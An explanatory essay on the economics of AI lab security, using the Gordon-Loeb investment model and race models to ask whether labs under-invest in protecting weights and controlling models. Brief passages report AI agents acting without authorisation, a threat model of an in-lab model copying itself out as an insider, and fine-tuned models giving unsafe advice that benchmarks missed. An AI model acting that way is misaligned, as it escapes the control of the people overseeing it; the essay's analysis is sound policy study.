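# Private incentives for AI security and control, and how the security of AI labs is assessed

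## The claim that labs spend too little on security and control

A few companies, usually called labs, train the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Labs decide largely for themselves how much to spend on protecting their models from theft and keeping the models' behaviour within bounds, because most risk management in the industry is still voluntary. A familiar argument from the economics of security is that they will spend too little, because a lab pays the full cost of protection while other people bear much of the harm if it fails. Economists call that harm an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. According to the same argument, competition between labs makes the shortfall worse.

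### Model weights and what a thief could do with them

A modern AI model is a neural network, a fixed pattern of arithmetic with a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the outputs are good, and the resulting numbers are the model's weights. The largest models' weights fill terabytes of storage, but they are data, so anyone who gets full access to them can copy them.

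Weights are worth stealing because producing them accounts for nearly all of a model's cost. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). A thief avoids paying for the data, computing and research that went into training. To use the stolen weights, the thief needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (its structure before training), which it may be possible to infer from the weights.

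On its own service, a lab can block dangerous requests, look for patterns of abuse, and close accounts. It cannot do any of this with a stolen copy of a model, and it cannot get the copy back. A rival could sell access to the copy, and a foreign intelligence service could use it to plan cyberattacks without being monitored. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

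A company can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In "distillation", it sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale.

### Security, alignment and control

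Security means protecting weights, research secrets and systems from theft, sabotage and misuse, whether by people or by AI systems. For example, most employees need to run a model but few need to read its weights, so a lab can keep the weights behind an interface that answers queries without ever releasing them.

Alignment is the degree to which a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers and the public intend. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice. This was a failure of alignment, since the models behaved worse than anyone wanted without an outsider breaking in. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed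 about the same, so the usual tests did not reveal the problem.

Control means measures such as monitoring, isolation and access limits that prevent harm even if a model is misaligned. *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (International Business Times, September 1, 2026) reported that Anthropic was pausing some training and evaluations after its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) had acted without authorisation. Such a pause limits what a model can do while people find out what went wrong, but it doesn't correct the model's aims.

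Security and control overlap when the model itself is the threat. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, treats a model running inside a lab as a possible insider threat because it might try to copy itself out of the company's systems. An insider is ordinarily an employee, contractor or supplier whose legitimate access makes theft or sabotage easier, and an AI agent with access to code and servers is in much the same position.

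### Where a lab stops spending

Suppose a lab first buys the protection that removes the most risk per dollar, so that each further measure removes less risk per dollar than the last. A lab that considers only its own costs and losses will stop at the private optimum, where the next measure would cost more than it could be expected to save the lab. The social optimum is the point where the next measure would cost more than it could be expected to save the lab and outsiders combined. A lab under-invests if it spends less than the social optimum.

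A hypothetical security measure would cost a lab $20 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a theft from 3% to 2%. If a theft would cost the lab $1 billion, the measure would save it an average of $10 million a year, so the lab would have no financial reason to buy it. If the theft would also cost outsiders $4 billion, the measure would save $50 million a year in total, which makes it worth buying for society as a whole.

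Competition can lower the stopping point even for a lab that has a great deal to lose. If the $20 million measure also delays a release, and the lab loses $15 million of profit to a competitor during the delay, the measure costs the lab $35 million. A lab with $2.5 billion of its own at stake would buy the measure at $20 million but not at $35 million. Much of the extra $15 million is not a loss to society, because customers get a similar product from the competitor.

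The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned of "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity by private firms generally, meaning that firms can spend too little without being careless or ignorant. Bengio and colleagues apply the same logic to AI, and add that the incentive to invest weakens further when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

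The argument from competition is weaker than the argument from externalities. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a formal model in which competing businesses that build products on a shared AI model generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. The company supplying the AI model may invest too little, since it captures only part of the value its safety work creates. The paper covers lower-impact errors, such as unqualified advice from a chatbot, and excludes catastrophes. It still shows that competition does not always reduce safety, and that the effect depends largely on whether a safety failure drives away the firm's customers.

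The socially optimal level of security is less than perfect, so a lab can leave some risks open without under-investing. In a separate study of how to govern AI security, RAND found that competitive pressure raises doubts about self-regulation, but also that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and shut out small firms.

### Three kinds of spending

The claim covers several kinds of work, and a lab's own motives are much stronger for some than for others.

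Private incentives are strongest for guarding weights and research secrets. A lab that loses them may lose its lead over its rivals, so it has a commercial reason to protect them even if it does not care about the public interest. But the lab's own loss depends on who the thief is. A rival that openly sells a copy takes customers away. A government that quietly uses stolen weights for espionage may cost the lab almost nothing in sales, though the harm to everyone else could be very large. Labs therefore have the least commercial reason to defend against governments, which are the hardest attackers to stop.

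Control of models used inside the lab is harder for outsiders to see. Labs often run their best models internally for months before customers get them. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition and was still months from release. Outsiders mostly hear about testing before release, which comes too late for this period. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, points out that such testing does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. The lab does have something at stake, because a model that sabotages research or leaks its own weights damages its maker first, but no customer will pay more for a well-monitored research cluster.

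Some alignment work helps sell models, because people prefer a model that follows instructions and does not insult them. The claim that labs spend too little concerns research on faults that customers do not notice, or would not blame on the lab. The "warm" models are a small example, since a buyer comparing benchmark scores would have seen little difference. Sharing results also weakens the incentive to fund research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likens safety research to basic science, with high costs at the start and large spillovers, meaning that much of the benefit goes to others. If one lab pays for a discovery and publishes it, its rivals can use it for free, so the lab gets a poor return even though society benefits.

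### Four explanations for weak security

Few people argue that the labs' present defences would stop a capable state. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, told the Financial Times in December 2026 that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic fully reaches level 3 on RAND's five-level scale of weight security. Anthropic had conceded in its August risk report that its safeguards were insufficient against capable states. But weak security does not by itself show that the labs spend too little. It could have at least four causes, probably in combination, and they call for different remedies.

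The main cause proposed in the claim is that **the harm falls on others**. If this is the main reason labs underspend, we would expect a lab to guard against losses it would bear itself and neglect those that only others would bear. We would also expect it to spend more when a law or contract shifts those losses onto it. OpenAI's response to a threat to its own property in 2025 fits the first part of this. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes how the company brought in stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff, and reportedly sped up this work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output. But a lab that had underrated the danger and then learned better would have done the same.

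If the cause were **pressure to move fast**, labs would skip measures that are cheap but slow, and would readily accept them once their rivals had to adopt them too. Strong security does take time. Rosen's list of what labs need includes isolating systems from outside networks and restricting employees' access, and she expects such steps to slow model development. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a forum post, describes the obstacles a researcher would face: waiting for approval before running an experiment, losing access to a workspace because of a false alarm, or being unable to export a large set of results in case it reveals too much about the weights. But labs have sometimes accepted delays anyway, which counts against this explanation. Anthropic's pause in September 2026 is one example, and OpenAI had paused work of its own the month before over cybersecurity risks.

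Another possible explanation for weak security is **technical difficulty**. RAND lists 38 ways of attacking a lab's weights, from bribery to software flaws that defenders do not yet know about (zero-days), and notes that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Intruders have got into US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. Intelligence agencies have a clear motive to keep secrets, so their failures support this explanation. But if difficulty were the whole explanation, labs would lack only the hardest protections, so a lab without the routine ones must have some other reason. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the US National Security Agency, thinks the labs could do "a lot more", which implies that difficulty is not what limits them now. Difficulty and incentives can also reinforce each other. *AI companies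 are not on track to secure model weights*, another forum post, estimates that the highest level of security could take five years of research and massive investment, and a company has little reason to start a project of that size if much of the benefit goes to others.

The last explanation is **growth or misjudgment**, where a company expands faster than its security team can follow, or its managers get the threat wrong. If this is the cause, lapses should hurt the lab as much as anyone, and the lab should fix them soon after somebody points them out, with no change in the law or in what rivals do. After security researchers got into Anthropic's workplace chat in October 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, commented that both Anthropic and OpenAI build mainly on Slack, a commercial messaging service, because "no one has the time to figure out something better". Those chats hold the labs'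 own secrets, so an externality does not explain the lapse very well, although "no time" could as easily mean haste. The Washington Times (2024) reported a clearer case of bad reasoning, in which a security official at one lab was unworried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared. That doesn't rule out theft, since a spy could keep stolen work secret. The story passed through several people before reaching the newspaper, and it doesn't show how common the error is.

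### What kinds of evidence exist

Economic models can show whether the claim is logically consistent and which assumptions it needs. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), for instance, concludes from a model that a firm will deploy capable AI at least as widely as would be best for society when part of the loss from a breach falls on outsiders. The model cannot be used to determine how large that part is for a real lab. Experiments on user preferences can isolate cause and effect, but they test features that users can see, and users don't choose a chatbot based on its developer's insider-threat programme.

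Gradings by security experts are closer to the facts, but they measure how weak a defence is and don't show why it is weak. They also depend on access. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments behind the December 2026 story without seeing the company's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), which adds that Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report. The labs know far more and choose what to disclose. Outside testers who are given access rely on the companies' goodwill and must "stay on their good side", as one interviewee put it in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

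Incidents are the most concrete evidence, but they are a badly skewed sample. Most of the advanced groups that carry out long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A short list of known thefts may therefore reflect either good defences or poor detection. Comparing labs does not help much either, because bigger labs attract more attackers but also have more money to repel them.

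Pledges, budgets and release decisions are the most direct evidence about labs' incentives because they record what labs chose. The reasons for those choices must still be inferred. A lab that drops a safeguard just after a rival's release may be responding to competition, or it may have found that the safeguard did not work.

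## How a company decides what to spend on security

To find its private optimum, a lab has to estimate how quickly extra spending reduces the chance of theft. Two researchers at the University of Maryland developed the standard model for this to help ordinary companies protect information such as customer lists and strategic plans. It is also useful for thinking about model weights, and it shows how much the right budget depends on whose losses count.

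### The Gordon-Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models a company deciding how much extra to spend on protecting a single set of information. The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack would succeed if the company spent nothing extra. The potential loss, L, is what a breach would cost the company, multiplied by the probability that somebody attacks. Without extra spending, the company's expected loss is vL.

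Spending an amount z lowers the probability that an attack succeeds from v to S(z, v), the breach probability. Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar reduces S, but by less than the dollar before, and that no finite sum brings it to zero. The spending averts an expected loss of (v − S(z, v))L, so the net benefit is

(v − S(z, v))L − z.

This is largest at the spending level z* where

−S_z(z*, v)L = 1.

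Here S_z is the rate at which the breach probability changes as spending rises. The equation, known as the first-order condition, means that the last dollar spent should cut the expected loss by one dollar. If the first dollar would cut it by less than one dollar, the company should spend nothing.

To get further, Gordon and Loeb needed specific formulas for S, so they chose two families, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), in which α and β measure how productive the spending is. In both families, the best budget is below 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss, and often far below. A company that expects to lose $100 million would therefore spend no more than $37 million on extra protection.

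In the second family, some information is so exposed that protecting it isn't worth the money. Gordon and Loeb's example is a company's plan to sell one of its business units, which could leak through so many people that monitoring them all would be too expensive. A research idea that most of a lab's staff already know may be another example.

### An illustrative example

This example uses the first family with α = β = 1, so S = v/(z + 1), and measures money in billions of dollars. It assumes that an attack is certain and that v = 0.5, so the attack has an even chance of succeeding if the lab spends nothing extra. The first-order condition then gives z* = √(vL) − 1. The numbers are all invented, including the implication that the first billion dollars halves the chance of a theft.

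Suppose a theft would cost the lab $10 billion and outsiders another $90 billion.

| | Counting only the lab's loss | Counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Best spending | $1.24 billion | $6.07 billion |
| Chance that the theft succeeds | 22% | 7% |
| Expected cost to everyone, including the spending | $23.6 billion | $13.1 billion |

At the lab's chosen budget of $1.24 billion, the next dollar of security would save the lab one dollar and other people nine. Raising the budget to $6.07 billion would make everyone together about $10.5 billion better off on average but leave the lab about $3.3 billion worse off. The lab in this example has no rivals, understands the risk perfectly and makes no mistakes, so it under-invests only because most of the loss falls on others.

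With this formula, making the loss ten times as large also cuts the breach probability at the optimal level of spending only to about a third of what it was. A theft could therefore succeed even at a lab that spent the right amount for society.

### How reliable is the 37% limit?

Gordon and Loeb proved the limit for their two families and left open whether it applies to every function that satisfies their assumptions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson showed that it doesn't, by constructing functions that satisfy all of the assumptions but for which a company should spend up to 50% of the expected loss. Without one technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, the figure can come arbitrarily close to 100%. In Willemson's extreme cases, the breach probability falls in almost a straight line as spending rises, so each dollar reduces the risk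 nearly as much as the last, and the company has little reason to stop early. Willemson also points out that nobody has shown that Gordon and Loeb's families describe any real security programme. The same is true of the formula in the example above.

For labs, I'd be more worried about the assumption that the threat is fixed.

The Gordon-Loeb model assumes that the probability of an attack doesn't depend on what a company owns or how well it defends itself, whereas real attackers choose their targets. Baksy and Caratelli (2026), in *Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium*, model attackers who weigh the larger gain from breaching a larger firm against the lower chance of getting past its defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) compares Gordon-Loeb budgets with those from a model that includes a rational attacker, and finds the Gordon-Loeb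 budgets too low across a broad range of starting vulnerabilities. A defender may even do best by spending as much as the whole potential loss. So a lab can't justify a small security budget by citing the 37% limit. But if better defences just send attackers to another lab, part of the first lab's gain is a loss to the second, which slightly weakens the argument that labs under-invest in security.

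Another assumption is that a company can buy security a little at a time. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that a large enough fixed cost would lead a company to spend nothing. Protection against the most capable states probably does have large fixed costs, since it may need new hardware and differently designed data centres. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from February 2024, a former member of Anthropic's security team guessed that this protection would take about a third of a lab's total budget, but stressed that the figure was rough.

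Fixed costs can make the shortfall much worse. In the example, the budget that is best for the lab leaves it only about $1.5 billion better off than spending nothing, while the budget that is best for society leaves society about $37 billion better off. If the programme also had an entry cost of $5 billion, the lab would not start it, even though society would still gain about $32 billion. The lab could still buy cheaper measures that have no entry cost, so this problem applies mainly to the highest levels of protection.

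Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. They assume a risk-neutral company, one that cares only about average outcomes, and they doubt that anyone would be risk-neutral about a ruinous loss. For the worst thefts, then, the model can indicate the direction of the error but is a poor guide to its size. A lab also can't lose more than it owns, which limits how much of a very large loss it would take into account.

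### Security that buyers cannot see

Unlike other outsiders, customers can pay a lab to protect them. To do so sensibly, they need to know how good the protection is.

The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in 1970, using the market for used cars as his example. A buyer who can't tell a sound car from a bad one (a "lemon") will offer only an average price. Owners of sound cars then keep them off the market, and the average quality falls further. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, pioneers of the economics of information security, applied the same reasoning to software. If buyers can't tell a secure product from one that is only claimed to be secure, they won't pay extra for security, and the maker has less reason to provide it.

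*Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues, 2022) models firms that handle clients' assets and data. An attacker chooses a method, which determines how losses are split between a firm and its clients. Firms then choose their security and fees, clients choose a firm, and the attacker decides how hard to attack. When clients can't observe security, the attacker picks a method that hurts only clients, because a firm has little reason to prevent losses it doesn't bear and can't charge for preventing. When clients can observe security, they pay for it and firms provide much more.

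Paid security ratings help only partly in this model. If all the harm fell on clients, firms would buy ratings to advertise better protection. The attacker avoids this by shifting some of the harm back onto the firms, which then invest enough to protect themselves and don't buy a rating. A publicly known minimum standard works better, as does a rule making firms liable for all of their clients' losses. Either raises security to the level clients would have paid for if they could have seen it.

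A spy who quietly copies a lab's weights resembles the attacker in this model, but the stolen copy may harm people who have no dealings with the lab. A hospital attacked with the help of a stolen model would not have been paying for the lab's security, even if it could have inspected every server. Better information could therefore fix the problem of hidden quality without reducing the externality. Investors wouldn't correct the externality either, because they have a financial interest in the lab's losses but not in the hospital's.

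### Why a lab might protect its weights anyway

There is a good case that labs have plenty of reason to invest in security. Model weights are their main asset. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of developing leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and that, if this continues, the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. Anthropic's security team has also grown, from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024, according to the talk by a former member.

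Private companies can also be very good at keeping secrets when their profits depend on it. Situational Awareness, an essay on AI and national security written when GPT-4 was current, gives the example of quantitative trading firms. Some employees could destroy their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet these firms keep their edge.

Breaches that become public can be costly as well. Ahnert and colleagues cite research showing that shareholders lose more after a successful attack than the company pays in direct costs. *A Model of Information Security and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2021) cites an older study that puts the average cost of a revealed breach at a listed company at $1.6 billion. A theft by an intelligence service would cause neither kind of loss unless somebody discovered and disclosed it.

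De Cornière and Taylor also provide the best theoretical argument that customers can make a company spend enough. In their model, some buyers understand security and subtract the expected cost of a breach from what they are willing to pay. If a monopolist reduces that expected cost by a dollar per customer, it can charge a dollar more, so with enough such buyers it invests as much as society would want. Some large customers fit this description reasonably well, because they have IT specialists who question suppliers about security before signing a contract. Tsoy finds a related effect for AI safety. A model supplier gains from making its model safer even if its own reputation suffers no damage, because businesses that build on the model will pay a higher fee, but the supplier captures only part of the benefit.

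De Cornière and Taylor find that a monopolist spends as much on security as society would want, but in their model a breach harms only the company and its customers. When firms compete on price, they under-invest, and certification schemes that make security more visible can backfire.

What customers want protected also matters. A bank that uses a lab's model cares about the privacy of its documents and the reliability of the service, and a thief could copy the weights without affecting either. Some measures, such as vetting staff and separating networks, protect the weights as well as the things customers care about, so a lab that satisfies its largest customers will probably also protect its weights better. Customers have much less reason to pay for measures that protect only the weights.

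The former member of Anthropic's team thought that private incentives might be enough to get labs to level 3 on RAND's scale, and some of them to level 4, but not to level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable states. This is an informed opinion, not a measurement, but it seems about right given the arguments on both sides. A secret's value to its owner may also not be enough to protect it. In the talk's example, the United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter, and China still stole many of the plans through some of the less secure companies in the project, each of which presumably had far less to lose than the government.

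### What a lab loses when an old model is copied

The argument from asset value also depends on how long the asset stays valuable. A lab's best model earns a premium until something better replaces it, often within months. If the lab's loss from a theft in the illustrative example is $10 billion on release day and falls steadily to zero over a year, the lab has $2.5 billion left to lose after nine months. Protecting that amount alone would justify spending about $0.12 billion. At that level of spending, an attack would succeed 45% of the time, and the loss to outsiders might be as large as on release day.

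*Situational Awareness* supports the idea that an old model's weights may be worth little. The essay argues for extreme security, but it says that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would not help the Chinese government much. It describes a much greater danger in the theft of future weights and of algorithmic secrets, the research insights that make better models possible. It estimates that those secrets could be worth as much to China as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power.

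A lab can use the same isolated network or staff vetting to protect this year's weights, next year's weights and the research that leads from one to the other, so it should count its potential losses on all of them when it sets its security budget. Gordon and Loeb explicitly leave out the case of one investment that protects several sets of information. Including it would raise the private budget, perhaps by a lot, for a lab that expects to stay near the frontier.

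We would expect labs that respond well to their own interests to guard algorithmic secrets especially closely, because they could lose their lead for years if those secrets leaked. *Situational Awareness* instead describes labs where thousands of people had access, there were almost no background checks, and researchers talked too freely at parties. The essay relies partly on rumour and describes the labs of several years ago. If it was accurate, an externality is a poor explanation for the weak security, because the labs themselves had so much to lose. It seems more likely that they misjudged the risk or were reluctant to give up the openness that researchers were used to.

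The harm to outsiders can last much longer than the lab's commercial loss. A stolen model that can help somebody build a biological weapon can still do so two years later, even if its maker has released a better one. Safety training offers little protection once a thief has the weights. According to the talk, researchers at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, removed it from Meta's Llama 2 model for a few hundred dollars. Some dangers should fade, because defenders can use newer models to find and repair the software flaws that an older one could exploit, but there is no equally simple way to protect people against biological weapons.

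A thief could also use a stolen model to do AI research. *Situational Awareness* describes this as the most worrying kind of theft, because a country that was far behind could use the model to develop its own successors. By the time the stolen model was obsolete, the country might no longer need it.

A theft of data can harm organisations other than the one that was robbed. Chinese state hackers took 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which held information on people with security clearances. The CIA kept its staff records in a separate database. According to the talk, China was able to identify CIA officers posing as diplomats because they were missing from the stolen records, and the United States had to withdraw a number of them from their posts. The Office of Personnel Management didn't bear that harm and couldn't reverse it by improving its security afterwards.

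There is little evidence about the total size of such outside losses for AI. Bengio and colleagues discuss the problem under market failures, but say only that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised" to reduce harms to third parties. They cite earlier research and give one example, in which someone uses an AI system to create intimate imagery of a person without consent and the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. They don't estimate how much labs spend on security or how much they should spend. The example is clearly an externality, but it differs from weight theft, which also harms the lab and so gives it some reason to prevent the theft.

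Expert opinion doesn't supply the missing number either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, quotes an anonymous participant who blames under-investment in safety on "privatized profits but socialized harms". The participant argues that a developer could make trillions of dollars from sufficiently powerful AI but would never have to pay for the casualties if that AI caused human extinction. This comment restates the theory and shows only that one participant finds it convincing. The participant adds that the employees of every AI developer are in danger from the recklessness of the others, a risk that no lab can remove by improving its own security.

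## Models of competition between labs

The Gordon-Loeb model leaves out rivals, so it can't show whether competition makes a lab less careful. Economists study that question with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by switching alone. An equilibrium can be bad for every player. For example, two labs may both prefer a slow race to a fast one but still race fast, because a lab that slowed down alone would lose.

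### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The parameter e measures hostility between teams, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

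Suppose there are two teams and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains εse/µ on average. It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the added risk lowers its expected payoff by ε, an average loss of ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(2e). With µ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5. The chance of a disaster is then 50%, and neither team has gained an advantage.

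With n teams, the equilibrium safety level is s = µ/(en). Five teams in the same situation would choose a safety level of 0.2, giving an 80% chance of disaster. Each team now wins only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can choose. For example, suppose e = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could overtake it by dropping to just under 0.2, and a rival this hostile would prefer a nearly 20% chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.3, where the rival could win only by abandoning all precautions. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

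When µ = 2, the largest possible gap in capability counts for twice as much as dropping all precautions, and the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of a disaster.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

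In this model, more teams, more hostility between them and more information usually make the race more dangerous. But extra teams can reduce the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

The result about information depends on the model's assumptions. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a similar model in which a small lead makes victory more likely but not certain. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart and more when they learn that they are close. Public information is more dangerous than private information only if the race is very "decisive", meaning that a small lead nearly settles it. Decisive races are also at least as dangerous as others under most of the assumptions the paper tests.

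### Gan's model of a race between three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three labs numerically. At full speed, each lab uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% for research on more capable models, and 5% for safety research. Labs can change the capability share, but Gan holds the safety share fixed.

The race covers a "takeoff" period in which capability, F, rises from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can automate machine-learning engineering. At 1, it surpasses human scientists in every field. The hazard, which is the rate per month at which a catastrophe would occur, is

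λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S).

The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use. k(F) · dF/dt is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, so it grows with the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and a year of safety research at the 5% share multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. Adding up λ over the whole takeoff gives the cumulative hazard H, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spends more months there, and with Gan's baseline numbers the extra knowledge has the larger effect on H.

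In the model, three competing labs move faster than they would under a common rule that sets one research share for all of them to maximise their joint payoff. This is partly because they are competing for a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. It is also because a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, but each lab counts only its own third of the loss.

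Gan measures these forces by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule the answer is r, the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, because the only cost of delay is waiting longer for the payoff. For N racing labs it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ is the strength of the contest (0.075 a month) and π is the prize's share of everything at stake (50%). For three labs, Nr comes to 0.75% and the contest adds 7.5%. A racing lab therefore accepts a month of delay only if it reduces the hazard by about 8.3%, which is 33 times as much as the common rule requires.

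| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Shared hazard, but no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

(The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

Competition and the externality make each other worse, so it's hard to say how much of the danger comes from each. Removing competition first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the externality closes only 39%. The average is 65%. When Gan sets the risk of a full-speed takeoff at 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, so the externality accounts for more of the gap than competition does.

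Even the common rule reflects only the labs' interests. The externality in this model is the harm one lab does to the other two, and Gan leaves out losses and benefits to everyone else.

A safety requirement without a limit on the speed of research achieves much less than the common rule. If every lab had to use 25% of its compute for safety, racing labs would put the other 75% into capability research, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, it would be 4.1%. The racing labs leave no compute for customers because their payoff doesn't include customer revenue. For the same reason, as Gan acknowledges, a lab that could choose its safety share would move its customers' compute into safety. So the model can show that racing would undo part of the benefit if labs put more compute into safety, but not that they put in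 too little.

Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on safety audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model each lab has as much to gain from speeding up as before, and the race doesn't slow down. The audits could still reduce the risk by getting labs to do more safety work, but the model doesn't cover how well they would work.

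If one of the three labs cut its research to the level a common rule would set, the other two would slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall to 57%. This would achieve only 27% of the improvement from binding all three labs to the rule.

### How far to trust Gan's numbers

Nobody measured the model's main inputs. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The contest is strong in the model because weaker forces couldn't explain such a fast race. No separate evidence shows that the market for AI rewards a head start that much.

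If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no contest strength makes 50% an equilibrium. Each month is then so dangerous that hurrying can be safer, and a lab whose rivals chose 50% would do better by either almost stopping or going as fast as it could. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, labs race at the maximum of 95%.

The fit also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, because the shared hazard and ordinary impatience are then enough to push labs past 50% without any contest. Surveys of AI researchers cited by Gan give median risks of 5% to 10%, which are below that threshold. But those surveys don't cover a full-speed takeoff specifically, so the figure to compare with 11.8% is probably higher.

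The direction of the results is more reliable than their size. A research share of 0.06% is nearly a complete halt for more than five years, and labs might not accept that even if they agreed with every assumption. If the common rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the lowest chance of catastrophe it could achieve would be 47%.

### When rivals can restrain each other

The labs in Gan's model choose a speed once and keep it, so they can't respond to each other during the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its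 own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

If the danger of racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms that are level with each other can't sustain a slow pace, because either would gain by racing. If the danger is above (1 − g)α, they can stay level with the safety threshold, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. Between these two values, both outcomes are possible and the firms may get stuck in the worse one.

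In one of the paper's examples, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. If two firms are level and both keep to the threshold, each earns about 16% more than if both raced. But if one firm is ahead and its rival always races, the leader loses about 1.5% by slowing down until the rival catches up. Each firm's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and a credible promise could be enough to get both to slow down.

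Firms can restrain each other in this way only if they can see what the other is doing. If firms in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis can hide new models before deploying them, one firm can build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, a long enough delay before the rival notices makes restraint impossible. This is a realistic problem because labs keep their best models internal for months. Outside evaluators who report on internal progress could shorten the delay.

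The result is almost the reverse of the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, where information makes a race more dangerous. In that model, teams choose their level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to be less safe. Firms that can respond later can use the same information to punish a rival that speeds up.
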